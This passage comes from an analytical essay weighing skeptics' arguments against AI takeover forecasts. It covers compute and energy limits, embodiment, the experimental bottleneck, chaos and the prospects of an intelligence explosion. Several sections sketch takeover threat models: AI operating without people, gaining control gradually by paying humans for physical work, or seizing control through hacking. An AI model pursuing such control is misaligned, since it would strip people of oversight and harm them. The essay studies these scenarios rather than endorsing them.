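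They don't refute Dettmers, however, because wires, heat and manufacturing faults stop engineers long before Landauer's limit does. In his forum comments he argued that nobody could make silicon as dense as a brain, because it would overheat and because even memory chips with a few extra layers had too many manufacturing defects. The existence of brains proves that 20 watts can be enough for human intelligence, but not that people can manufacture anything as efficient.

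### How much computing power the brain has

Nobody knows how much of a brain's activity a computer would have to reproduce, so estimates of the computing power required differ enormously. In 1997 the roboticist Hans Moravec scaled up from the computation needed to do the retina's job. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated what it would take to simulate a brain at different levels of detail. Dettmers's estimate, in a 2015 blog post, counted much of the signal processing inside each neuron. Joseph Carlsmith compared several methods in a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy.

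| Estimate | Operations per second | H100 chips needed at full speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moravec | 10¹⁴ | One-tenth of a chip |
| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 10¹⁵ | 1 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, simulating when each neuron fires | 10¹⁸ | 1,000 |
| Dettmers | 10²¹ | 1 million |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, simulating the electrical activity within neurons | 10²² | 10 million |

The highest of these figures is a hundred million times the lowest, and Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for simulating individual molecules are far higher still. Much of the gap arises because simulating a brain is a different task from doing what a brain does. Carlsmith estimated the computation that would be enough for the second task, and thought it unlikely to take more than 10²¹ operations a second. He also warned that the right software might be very hard to create.

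A cluster of 100,000 H100s can do up to 10²⁰ operations a second. That is the computing power of 100,000 brains by Carlsmith's central estimate, or a tenth of one brain by Dettmers's. The cluster's chips draw 70 megawatts, as much power as 3.5 million brains use. The brain is therefore more energy-efficient, by a factor of 35 on Carlsmith's estimate and 35 million on Dettmers's.

The difference matters for forecasts of takeover. *Superintelligence* and similar accounts describe AI that can do without people, which requires running many copies at once. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* notes that this scenario basically fails if every robot needs 10,000 high-end GPUs to control it. At one GPU per robot, hardware would hardly be an obstacle. The skeptics' complaint that nobody understands intelligence has force here, because that lack of understanding leaves one of the forecast's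 main quantities uncertain by many orders of magnitude. But the uncertainty is about how much hardware it would take to match a brain at everything, and AI has already passed people at many kinds of work on machines that companies own today.

### Growth in effective compute

Developers can improve AI by buying more chips, buying better ones or finding better algorithms. Effective compute combines all three by multiplying computing power by the gains from better algorithms. Genewein and colleagues estimate that over the past decade computing power per dollar grew by a factor of about 1.5 a year, investment by 2.5 and algorithmic efficiency by 3. Together these multiply effective compute by 11.25 a year, which they round down to 10. They caution that each factor is uncertain, and cite another estimate of a sixfold gain from algorithms alone.

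Their hardware figure conflicts with Dettmers's claim that performance per cost stalled in 2018. The conflict may arise partly because Dettmers excludes features like shorter numbers, which he considers one-off gains. Chips have also become more expensive and used more power as they have improved. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025), Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that the H100 performs about three times as well as its predecessor, the A100, but it draws 700 watts, compared with 400 for the A100.

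Even if Dettmers is entirely right and computing power per dollar never improves again, the other two factors would still multiply effective compute by 7.5 each year.

| What keeps growing | Growth per year | Growth over five years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips, investment and algorithms | 11.25 times | About 180,000 times |
| Investment and algorithms | 7.5 times | About 24,000 times |
| Chips and algorithms | 4.5 times | About 1,800 times |
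| Algorithms only | 3 times | About 240 times |

If chips stopped improving, AI progress would slow much less than the title of Dettmers's essay implies. But the table wrongly treats the factors as independent. Researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, so a shortage of chips would probably slow algorithmic progress too.

Dettmers's own research illustrates how much software can achieve. In 2024 he took a small open model that could fix almost none of the bugs in SWE-bench, a test built from real software projects. The model kept misspelling function names. When he added a program that matched each misspelling to the nearest real name, it solved 7% of the problems. Similar repairs raised that to 24%, about level with the much larger GPT-4o, without a better chip. Since May 2024, volunteers have also competed to train a small language model as fast as possible on standard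 hardware. They cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. That is a 33-fold gain, though it came from many people tuning a single small model for one purpose. AI agents that joined late added at most 1% to 1.5%.

Investment is the factor most likely to run short. To keep increasing its spending 2.5 times a year, a company that spends $10 billion on computing today would have to spend nearly $1 trillion five years from now, almost a hundred times as much. A cluster with a hundred times as many chips as the one above would need 7 gigawatts for the chips alone, about the output of seven large nuclear reactors. Releasing a model trained with a hundred times more computation every two years would require capacity to grow tenfold each year, which You calls unrealistic.

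Even so, a halt at the frontier would not make AI scarce. Genewein and colleagues estimate that even if investment stopped growing, better chips and algorithms would cut the computing cost of a given task at least fourfold each year. At a fourfold rate, work that costs $1 billion now would cost about $250,000 in six years and under $1,000 in ten. The most demanding work might still require the newest models, but a halt would give people who fear large numbers of present-day AI systems no reason to fear them less.

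### Testing the forecast against 2026

Dettmers made his forecast at the end of a slow period for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The newsletter Transformer reported that GPT-5, released in 2025, used less pretraining computation than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of that year. If pretraining computation had kept growing at its earlier rate, training GPT-5 would have used about half of them for three months, by You's estimate. Dettmers saw the slowdown as a sign that scaling was near its end. The people Transformer interviewed mostly blamed a temporary shortage of chips and data centers, together with cheaper ways to improve models after pretraining.

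OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, reports the pretraining loss of the company's models from GPT-3.5 onward. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to the correct next piece of text, in this case OpenAI's own code, so lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct next piece rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

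METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to the record of pretraining loss. In that fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Under the usual scaling laws, steady growth in computation brings smaller and smaller reductions in loss, so the curve should have flattened.

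OpenAI attributes the curve mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation, although AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of its most recent models. The pseudonymous forum writer gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research and a stock of unused computing power all at once. If so, the average over the whole period is a better guide to the future than the steep part at the end. Zvi Mowshowitz mentions doubts about the measurement in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. OpenAI changed how it splits text into pieces between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, it had little unseen text to test on, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artifact. Mowshowitz considers that possible but doubts it.

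Other companies' figures make it less likely that the whole improvement is an artifact. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data, with text split in the same way, and reported 0.819, close to the figure for the model underlying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, December 4, 2026) gives Anthropic's own curve, which also falls over time. Anthropic's progress may not depend mainly on larger computers, either. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (Rodriguez) describes a METR investigation which found that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR ruled out added computing power as the cause. Its best guess was that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the speedup, but Anthropic removed most of the supporting evidence from the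 public version of the report.

Loss also leaves out much of what makes models better. It barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, while OpenAI's models improved greatly through reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and longer reasoning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress sped up on three of four measures around when reasoning models arrived. The field can keep improving for a long time if it keeps finding features like reasoning, even if developers can add each one only once, as Dettmers could argue.

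The year's results contradict Dettmers's suggestion that AI was reaching a plateau, and they count heavily against his view that research on the models had little left to find. They do not contradict his claim about the cost of progress. OpenAI published how far its loss fell but not what each reduction cost, and a company can make steady progress by spending exponentially more for as long as it can afford to. The results do not measure performance per cost or the expense of moving data. Two years from his essay would be December 2027, so his deadline has not fully passed either.

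Developers could settle much of this by publishing how much computation, energy and money went into each model, alongside its loss. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has suggested measuring loss in bits per byte, which doesn't depend on how a company splits up text. If loss kept falling at a fixed budget, Dettmers would be wrong about how much researchers have left to discover. If it fell only as fast as budgets rose, he would be right about the cost, and forecasters could work out roughly when the money or electricity would run out. It would be quicker to see whether the recent pace lasts. OpenAI expects new transformative abilities when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. Loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months at the pace METR measured after February 2026, but would take nearly three years at the earlier pace. Hardware would not necessarily be the cause of a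 slowdown, because some of the text is inherently unpredictable and nobody knows how low the loss can go.

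## Does intelligence need a body and contact with the world?

Many skeptics think intelligence needs embodiment, meaning a body, or sensors and actuators, through which a system acts on the world and learns from it. Even a model that predicted text perfectly would know the world only from what people had written about it. The skeptics may be making any of three separate claims. They may mean that a mind cannot become intelligent at all without a body, that it needs data about the physical world that text does not contain, or that it needs experiments, which take time however fast it thinks. For example, a doctor could learn all her medicine from books and still have to wait a week to see whether a treatment worked.

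### Whether a mind needs a body to become intelligent

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued from the 1960s onward that AI researchers had misunderstood how people cope with the world. Someone making tea in a friend's kitchen relies on her familiarity with kettles and cupboards, not on a theory of kitchens, and stops to reason only when something goes wrong. Physics World's *why artifical intelligence has brought scientists and philosophers together* explains that putting a frame around a situation turns it into an artificial world. This works well for chess, but a robot that had to respond to every situation would need a "frame of all frames", which doesn't exist, so more knowledge or computing power would not help.

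This is a version of the frame problem, the difficulty of explaining how a physical system can tell what is relevant as its situation changes. Wheeler (2008) writes in *Cognition in Context* that Dreyfus blamed the problem partly on the assumption that intelligent behavior depends on internal representations of the world. Jaeger and his colleagues argued similarly that rules for noticing what matters would need further rules, without end.

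Rodney Brooks, a roboticist then at MIT, concluded that AI research should be based on mobile robots. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni replied in *Intelligence without Robots* that robots were neither necessary nor sufficient, even for studying complete agents in real surroundings. An operating system or a database is also a real environment, and experiments there are cheaper and easier to repeat. Today's AI agents work mostly in environments like these.

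Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that computers could reach an adult's level at checkers or intelligence tests fairly easily, but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. This is known as Moravec's paradox, and the usual explanation is that perception and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning had very little time to evolve. The paradox helps explain why robots lag behind chatbots. But it is evidence against the claim that a mind needs a body, because it suggests that a machine could reason well long before it could do simple physical tasks such as tying a shoelace.

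Language models have since done much of what the claim seemed to rule out. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Brooks concedes that they succeeded without any of the grounding in real-world experience that everyone had thought necessary, and that this surprised most researchers, including him. In 1948, Alan Turing thought the sure way to make an intelligent machine was to replace every part of a man with machinery and let the result roam the countryside, although "the danger to the ordinary citizen would be serious". He decided this was too hard with the technology he had.

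The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen stresses the importance of bodies and living processes, but he too thinks that language models have got around the frame problem. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), he calculates that a 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms, too many for any computer to compare. A language model doesn't have to compare them, because it picks only the next few words and has learned from human writing which words are plausible in that context. The people who wrote that text had bodies, so Dreyfus may have been right that a sense of relevance comes from living in the world, even if a machine can acquire it from their writing.

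Human development is a better argument that intelligence needs a body. François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, pointed out in a 2017 essay that children who grow up in the wild never acquire language or other human abilities. He also doubted that a newborn human brain in an octopus's body would learn to use its eight limbs. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky answers that a species comes to depend on whatever its surroundings always supply. Nearly every child has had light and human company, so there was no selection pressure for brains that could develop without them. Engineers building an AI are not bound by that history. He adds that people could learn to control octopus arms with the same general learning ability they use to learn to fly airplanes.

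The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives an idea of how much work a system can do without a body. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects, including some in architecture and product design, at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The index includes only work that people can do remotely, so it doesn't show how much of the work in the whole economy requires a body. But these results are very hard to reconcile with the view that intelligence can't develop without a body, unless "intelligence" means something other than the ability to do such work.

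### LeCun's case for world models

LeCun makes the narrower claim that machines need data from the physical world. At Davos in January 2026 he said that language models had succeeded "because language is easy", according to *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026). He said they could pass the bar exam and write code, but there were still no household robots and no cars that could drive themselves everywhere. He had left Meta two months earlier and founded a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, to try another approach.

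LeCun wants to build AI systems with world models, which predict what will happen next and what the system's own actions would cause. A shopper with a good world model doesn't pull a tin from the bottom of a stack, because she can foresee that the stack will fall. LeCun's systems are meant to learn their world models from video. They predict at the level of objects and concepts rather than every pixel, just as someone who sees a glass slip off a table can predict that it will break without knowing where each piece will land.

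LeCun's main evidence is a comparison of how much data language models and children take in. A large language model trains on text that would take a person half a million years to read. By the age of four, a child has been awake for only about 16,000 hours but has taken in a similar amount of data through the eyes. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence, Brodsky reports in *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*.

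The comparison is less convincing than it looks because the same amount of data can contain very different amounts of useful information. Two glimpses of a kitchen a second apart are nearly identical, whereas a physics textbook condenses centuries of observation into a few hundred pages. LeCun says blind children get their data through touch instead. But touch carries much less data than sight, and blindness does not make children less intelligent, so the quantity can't be what matters most. A child's ability to push things and find out what happens may matter more, and neither text nor video provides that.

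LeCun also says he cannot imagine AI agents working unless they can predict the consequences of their actions. Yet agents built on language models already finish long software tasks. Either these models have learned to predict consequences well enough inside a computer, or agents need less foresight than he thinks. His argument is stronger for physical work, where a mistake such as breaking a glass cannot be undone the way an edit to a file can.

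Other experts doubt that world models are as new or as sufficient as LeCun suggests. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Brodsky that AI had used them since the 1950s. He said that a single detailed model makes planning intractable, since nobody could plan a vacation by working out 800 million muscle movements. People plan at many levels, from booking the flight down to moving a finger. Pedro Domingos of the University of Washington thought AI could develop its own world models, but said that nobody yet knew how.

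At Davos, Hassabis also said that AI was "nowhere near" AGI and might need one or two more breakthroughs. He listed learning from a few examples, continuous learning, better long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning, but he did not list a body. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected AI to do research worthy of a Nobel Prize within two years.

Developers could settle much of this disagreement by training two models with the same amount of computation, one mainly on text and the other on video, and then having both practice the same household tasks for the same number of hours. If the video model learned much faster and the gap remained as both models grew, LeCun would be right that text leaves out something important. If the gap closed, text would be a slower way to learn the same things.

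### Lawrence's embodiment factor

A person takes in a great deal of data but can pass on very little. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence thinks this is the fundamental difference between human and machine intelligence. Lawrence (2017), in *Living Together*, defines a ratio that he calls the embodiment factor:

embodiment factor = computing power / rate of communication

A high factor means an intelligence is locked in and can share only a tiny part of what it computes. He gives these rough figures.

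| | Desktop computer | Person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing power, in operations per second | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁸ |
| Communication, in bits per second | 10⁹ | 10² |
| Embodiment factor | 10 | 10¹⁶ |

If each operation produced one bit, the computer would need ten seconds to send out one second's computation, and the person would need more than 300 million years. Lawrence (2026) now estimates 20 minutes for a machine and 5 billion years for a person. He compares a person to a Formula 1 engine in a car with bicycle wheels, which needs extraordinary control to get any of its power onto the track.

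Lawrence thinks that people developed elaborate models of one another to make up for this. In one of his examples, a woman's mother is seriously ill, and her partner comes home to find her silent on the sofa. He goes to make her favorite hot drink, and when she hears the kettle boil she bursts into tears, because she realizes that he knows. The sound of the kettle contains almost no information, but she can infer a great deal from it. After a stroke, the French editor Jean-Dominique Bauby could communicate only by blinking an eyelid, at about six bits a minute, but he still dictated a memoir. An adult mind can therefore go on working with very little use of its body, though Bauby had grown up with full use of his.

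The size of the gap depends heavily on what one counts. Lawrence's figure for the brain estimates the computing power needed to simulate it. Carlsmith's estimate for doing what the brain does is 10¹⁵ operations a second, which would lower the human factor to 10¹³. An H100 chip on Lawrence's gigabit connection would have a factor of about a million. The human factor would then be ten million times the machine's, instead of a thousand trillion times.

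The embodiment factor also gives no reason to think a machine needs a body. People had to develop intuitions about other minds because they communicate slowly. Machines might never need to develop such intuitions, but they can learn a good deal about them from novels and letters. Lawrence concludes that people should fear non-sentient intelligence rather than sentient intelligence.

### The abstraction barrier

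Learning secondhand might limit a machine to concepts that people already have. Genewein and colleagues call this hypothesis, which comes from their co-author Alexander Lerchner, the abstraction barrier. People formed concepts like force by observing the world and testing their ideas against it. A language model starts from finished concepts and mostly recombines them, so its progress might slow once it has mastered what people know. Individual systems might then level off near human ability and exceed it only in speed and memory.

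To illustrate the hypothesis, Genewein and colleagues imagine a model trained on as much text as today's models, but text that contains only scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it's highly unlikely that such a model could reason its way to general relativity or quantum mechanics, because it would lack calculus and the ideas of universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

They are probably right about the outcome, but that outcome would not show that the model couldn't form concepts. A human genius who spent her life in a library of 1600 would also have failed, because the library lacked the measurements that later physicists had to explain. A fairer experiment would train a model only on text from before 1900, then give it the raw measurements physicists made over the next thirty years. If it arrived at something like quantum mechanics, the abstraction barrier would not exist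 in the form Lerchner suggests. If it only patched up the old theories, even with a great deal of computing power, that would strongly support his view.

AlphaGo Zero surpassed every human player without studying a human game, which is evidence that a machine can find ideas that people did not give it. But the rules of Go gave it a perfect simulation to experiment in, and nobody has one for a cell or an economy. Genewein and colleagues therefore describe an "Embodied Bottleneck". A system might propose new physical laws at digital speed, but it would have to test them in the real world, so its understanding might grow only as fast as experiments allow.

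### Hands and touch

The case for needing physical data is strongest for robots. Brooks, who now runs a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots, says the usual robot hand is still two fingers that move together and apart, a design from the mid-1960s. Many groups have built hands with jointed fingers, but none has shown much general dexterity or proved tough enough for industry. His colleague Benjie Holson lists fifteen challenges for humanoid robots that any eight-year-old could manage, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out or cleaning peanut butter off their own hands.

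Figure and Tesla hope to teach such skills by training robots on videos of people's hands at work. Brooks calls it "pure fantasy" to expect this to produce humanlike dexterity within decades. Video doesn't record how hard a person grips or what she feels. In another common method, operators steer a robot through the same short task hundreds of times, but they feel little or nothing of what it touches. Holson estimates that the resulting robots are accurate only to within one to three centimeters, which is enough for folding towels.

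Brooks also argues that engineers helped earlier learning systems more than people remember. Speech recognition, for instance, started from sound that engineers had first processed with methods from telephone research into what listeners need to understand speech. He sees no comparable body of work on touch. This is a specific and plausible reason to expect slow progress, though Brooks has a commercial interest in robots that are not humanoid.

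A simulation can leave out much of what makes real objects hard to handle, so Claude Fable 5.2's success on RoboDojo, the simulated robot test, does not directly test Brooks's claim. Driverless taxis are better evidence of progress in the real world, and Brooks says people have come to expect them to drive in cities as well as humans do, but driving involves far less touching than housework does. If robots trained only on video could do most of Holson's tasks in homes they had never seen, Brooks would be wrong about the importance of touch.

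Poor dexterity would matter most in forecasts where AI kills everyone and continues without people, because it would need machines to repair power lines and make chips. Dexterity would matter less in forecasts where AI gains control gradually, since an AI with money can pay people to do the physical work.

### Thinkism and the limits of the environment

In The Technium's *Thinkism*, his original essay on the subject, Kelly accepts that an AI could be smarter than people and would speed up science. But he denies that it could skip experiments, because without them an intelligence "can have thoughts but not results". This claim doesn't depend on whether robots become dexterous. He imagines that someone recognizes the first smarter-than-human AI in 2045, on the futurist Ray Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and says "not much" would happen the next day. He contrasts this with a scenario from believers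 in a rapid takeoff, in which the AI works out protein folding within hours, orders custom proteins from laboratories by email, and two days later has a device that can build advanced nanotechnology.

AlphaFold can now quickly predict the structures of most proteins, as the believers had hoped. But it learned from well over a hundred thousand structures that laboratories had worked out over decades, as Kelly would have expected.

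Chollet's argument is broader than Kelly's. He holds that people's surroundings, not their brains, now limit what they can achieve, since even a very clever human raised in the jungle would be "but a hairless ape". If brainpower were the limit, he argues, people with exceptional IQs would have exceptional power over the world, and they don't. He expects an AI in the modern world to face the same limits, and he expects civilization as a whole to keep improving AI at a roughly steady pace.

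MIRI replies that the differences between people are too small to show what much larger differences in intelligence would do. Even Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than other people's, or ten thousand times faster. The smartest chimpanzees don't build rockets, but that doesn't imply that humans can't reach the Moon. Yudkowsky accepts that an agent needs some experience before it can solve a particular problem, but says this doesn't mean the agent needs a lot of it.

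He uses coin flips to explain how experience narrows down an answer. If an observer starts with no idea how often a coin lands heads and sees *M* heads and *N* tails, a rule due to Laplace puts the chance of heads on the next flip at

(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

Suppose the coin lands heads 73% of the time. After nine heads and three tails, the rule gives 10/14, or 71%, but the typical error after 12 flips is about 13 percentage points. It falls to about three points after 200 flips and one point after about 2,000. Yudkowsky is right that a useful answer may need very little data. But thinking harder about the first 12 flips will not make the answer more precise, which supports Kelly. A cleverer observer could measure the coin's balance instead, but that would also be an experiment.

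How much faster thinking speeds up research depends on how much of the time researchers spend waiting. If thinking becomes *s* times as fast and waiting takes up a share *w* of a project, the project becomes

1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*) / *s*)

times as fast. If experiments take up two months of a ten-month project, researchers who think a thousand times as fast will finish about five times sooner, and even instant thinking won't do better than that. Yudkowsky guesses that if AI researchers thought a thousand times as fast, AI might progress 50 times as fast. By this formula, waiting could take up only about 2% of their time. He expects them to choose smaller experiments that finish sooner, which is reasonable in computing but often impossible in biology.

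Heylighen applies the point to recursive self-improvement. He argues that an AI can't gain a much broader understanding of the world than its data contain by working on itself, though he grants that neural networks may find patterns in existing data that people have missed. People spent millennia turning observations into written knowledge, and AI has now absorbed most of it. Heylighen thinks good new data will have to come from people who work with AI, microscopes, satellites and other instruments, and that no AI could collect it on its own. His argument that AI needs new data is much better than his argument that it couldn't get this data alone. An AI could pay a laboratory to run its experiments, as many small companies do.

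### An enzyme and a drug

In September 2026 Anthropic announced a discovery of this kind. About 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defense that biologists adapted for editing genes. The search took about 20,000 agent-hours, or roughly ten years of full-time work for one person. CNN reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) that nobody yet knew what the system does. It also reported that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research in Copenhagen, considered the finding essentially the same as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude.

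The agents could search so quickly because other people had already collected and sequenced the DNA. To find out what an enzyme does, biologists generally have to make it and watch it act on other molecules or in living cells. The search took less than a day instead of the years a person would have needed, but the question it raised was still unanswered a few weeks later. A few weeks is not long in biology, so the case doesn't show how much the laboratory work will slow the research.

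Medicine has much longer waits. On September 9, 2026, Insilico Medicine gave rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it had found with AI, to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial. In the company's announcement, the lead investigator expects approval in three to four years if all goes well, which means late 2029 or 2030. Even if an AI had designed the drug in an afternoon, doctors would still have to watch patients long enough to learn whether it slows the scarring. A larger trial would give a more precise result but not make the disease develop faster.

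Some of that delay comes from caution and regulation, however. A drug company has to show that its product is safe. Someone who wanted to do harm could skip that step but would still have to find out whether the method worked. The delay also depends on the field. A program can test an attack on a computer network in seconds, and AI research depends more on computing time than on laboratory experiments. Kelly's argument therefore counts most against forecasts in which an AI quickly invents new biology or nanotechnology, and very little against those in which it takes control by hacking.

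Choosing experiments better could also shorten the wait. To measure by how much, researchers could give an AI system and a team of biologists the same automated laboratory and the same set of enzymes with unknown functions, then count the experiments and days each needed. If the AI needed nearly as many experiments as the biologists, Kelly would be right that real-world experiments limit the pace of progress. If it needed a hundredth as many, years of laboratory work could shrink to weeks, even though each experiment would take as long as it does now.

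## How much more can greater intelligence predict and achieve?

An AI can learn the rules that govern a process through experiments, but even perfect knowledge of them may not be enough to predict what will happen next. Some skeptics conclude that a superintelligence would have little advantage over people wherever events are inherently unpredictable. Others expect AI to surpass people at most things, but doubt that it could keep improving itself for long enough to leave them far behind.

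### Chaos and the pinball table

A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, gives a simple case. A ball bounces without friction between three round posts. Each post has a radius *R* of 2 centimeters, and the gap *L* between posts is at least 5 centimeters. If the ball arrives slightly off its expected line, it strikes a slightly different part of the curved surface. An error of size *e* changes the angle of that surface by at least *e*/*R*, and the bounce doubles the change. By the time the ball reaches the next post, the error has grown to at least

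(2*L* / *R*) × *e* = (2 × 5 / 2) × *e* = 5*e*

Twelve bounces multiply the error by 5¹², or about 244 million. An error the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ meters, becomes 2.4 centimeters, so a ball aimed at the middle of a post could miss it altogether.

Better instruments do little to extend predictions of a pinball's path. A player who could place the ball to within a tenth of a millimeter could predict about three bounces, and a player with a hundred times that precision could predict about six. Quantum mechanics allows far more precision for something as heavy as a pinball than the atom's width that Heninger treats as the limit, but the extra precision would add only about ten bounces. The weather is chaotic too, and detailed forecasts stop being useful after about ten days.

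Intelligence can still be useful at pinball, because an agent that can keep correcting a system needs to predict only as far as its next correction. Heninger argues that a player who cannot predict what will happen cannot plan a strategy that works consistently, yet he also describes how professionals do so. They catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a ramp that returns it to them, and keep it away from the posts. In the discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* on the forum LessWrong, one reader quotes Gwern's remark that professionals can keep a ball in play for days, until they are too tired to go on. Another reply gives the example of experimental fusion reactors, where the hot gas is extremely chaotic and would escape within milliseconds if fast, fairly simple control systems didn't repeatedly correct it.

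This reply is right about pinball, but it assumes that the agent can watch the system and act on it quickly enough, which nobody can yet do with a hurricane. Chaos is therefore a much stronger objection to stories in which an AI makes a long plan in advance and everything goes as expected than to those in which it changes its plan as events unfold, as human generals and politicians do.

### Predicting what people will do

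To take control, an AI would mainly have to predict people. In 2020 Matthew Salganik and colleagues published the results of the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for American children at age fifteen, including their school grades and whether their families had faced eviction. The teams had data on more than 4,000 families, with up to 13,000 facts about each, from the child's birth to age nine. The best models accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in grades and in material hardship, and about a twentieth in the other four outcomes. They did barely better than a simple formula that used four facts about each family.

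This may mean that lives are inherently hard to predict, because no survey of a nine-year-old could reveal that a parent would fall ill five years later. But the surveys may also have left out things that mattered, and the teams had outcomes for only half the families to learn from, which is very little data for modern methods. An AI that could read a family's messages would know much more than the teams did, but it still wouldn't know that the parent would fall ill.

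Forecasting public events gives a more direct comparison between AI and people. In ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, people and AI models estimate the probabilities of events that have not happened yet, so the models cannot have read the answers. The test uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25. In October 2025, superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, scored 0.081, and the best AI model scored 0.101. The institute projected that AI would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

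Drawing level would not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who predicted that AI would not do meaningfully *better* than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. Nor do the scores show how much room there is above the superforecasters. Suppose that every question is about an event with a true chance of 90%. A perfect forecaster always answers 90%, and has an average score of

0.9 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.1 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.09

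Nobody could consistently beat a score of 0.09 on those questions, though the same score would be mediocre on questions with more predictable answers. An AI could also be useful without being more accurate than the best people, because there are few superforecasters and an AI could forecast thousands of events a day.

### Human expertise and the record of games

Even if prediction has limits, people may be far from reaching them. Kaj Sotala makes this point in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, where he reviews research on human experts. He describes a fire lieutenant whose crew sprayed water on a kitchen fire with little effect. The room was hotter than it should have been, and too quiet for such a hot fire. He felt uneasy and ordered everyone out, and soon afterward the floor collapsed into a basement fire nobody had known about. He couldn't explain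 his decision at the time and put it down to extrasensory perception. Researchers think he had compared the scene with many earlier fires he remembered and noticed that it didn't fit.

If expertise consists largely of such comparisons, an AI could improve on it by learning from far more cases than a person sees in a career. It could also run longer and more detailed simulations of unfamiliar situations. Sotala concludes that AI could substantially improve on human intelligence, and that nobody can rule out this happening fairly quickly.

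However, people become experts only where they get good feedback. Sotala reproduces a 1992 list by the psychologist James Shanteau, in which weather forecasters, chess masters, livestock judges and accountants perform well, while clinical psychologists, parole officers, stockbrokers and intelligence analysts perform badly, even with long experience. A weather forecaster makes the same kind of prediction every day and soon learns whether it was right, whereas many people in the second group face varied cases and seldom find out.

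An AI trained on millions of parole records would get the feedback that a parole officer lacks. But most of the occupations on the second list involve predicting what people will do, and the models in the Fragile Families Challenge did poorly even though they had outcomes to learn from. Better feedback would probably help, but some of the errors may come from chance.

Chess shows how much room for improvement there can be beyond the best human performance. Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was 2,882, and the best programs have ratings of around 3,600. Programs and people have separate rating lists, so the comparison is rough, but a gap that size implies the program would win about 98% of the points against Carlsen. Before computers overtook people, nobody could have known from grandmasters' games that so much better play was possible.

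Games may still be a poor guide to other tasks, because they lack most of what makes those tasks hard. The rules never change, both players can see the whole board, and a program can play millions of practice games and learn the result of each immediately. None of this is true of a war or an election. The two sides in a game also start equal. A reader in the LessWrong discussion observes that even an infinitely intelligent Go player would lose to an average one who started with enough extra stones. An AI that starts without money, allies or legal rights has a similar handicap, and skill might not make up for it. Another reader replies that people are giving AI as many advantages as they can.

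The meaning of "far above" is also unclear, even in chess. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that chess ratings are logarithmic, so every 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. If programs gain 400 points each decade, their rating rises linearly while their odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, and both descriptions are correct. Ord thinks measures of general intelligence have the same problem, and that there may be no fact about which scale is right.

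### Thorstad's doubts about an intelligence explosion

If AI can improve itself, we can infer little from present systems about how capable it will eventually become. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but doubts that their intelligence would then accelerate for long enough to put them several orders of magnitude above people. A period of fast growth would not be enough, because fast growth often slows. A 1960 model of world population, for example, fitted past data well and implied that the population, which is now a little over eight billion, would become infinite in November 2026.

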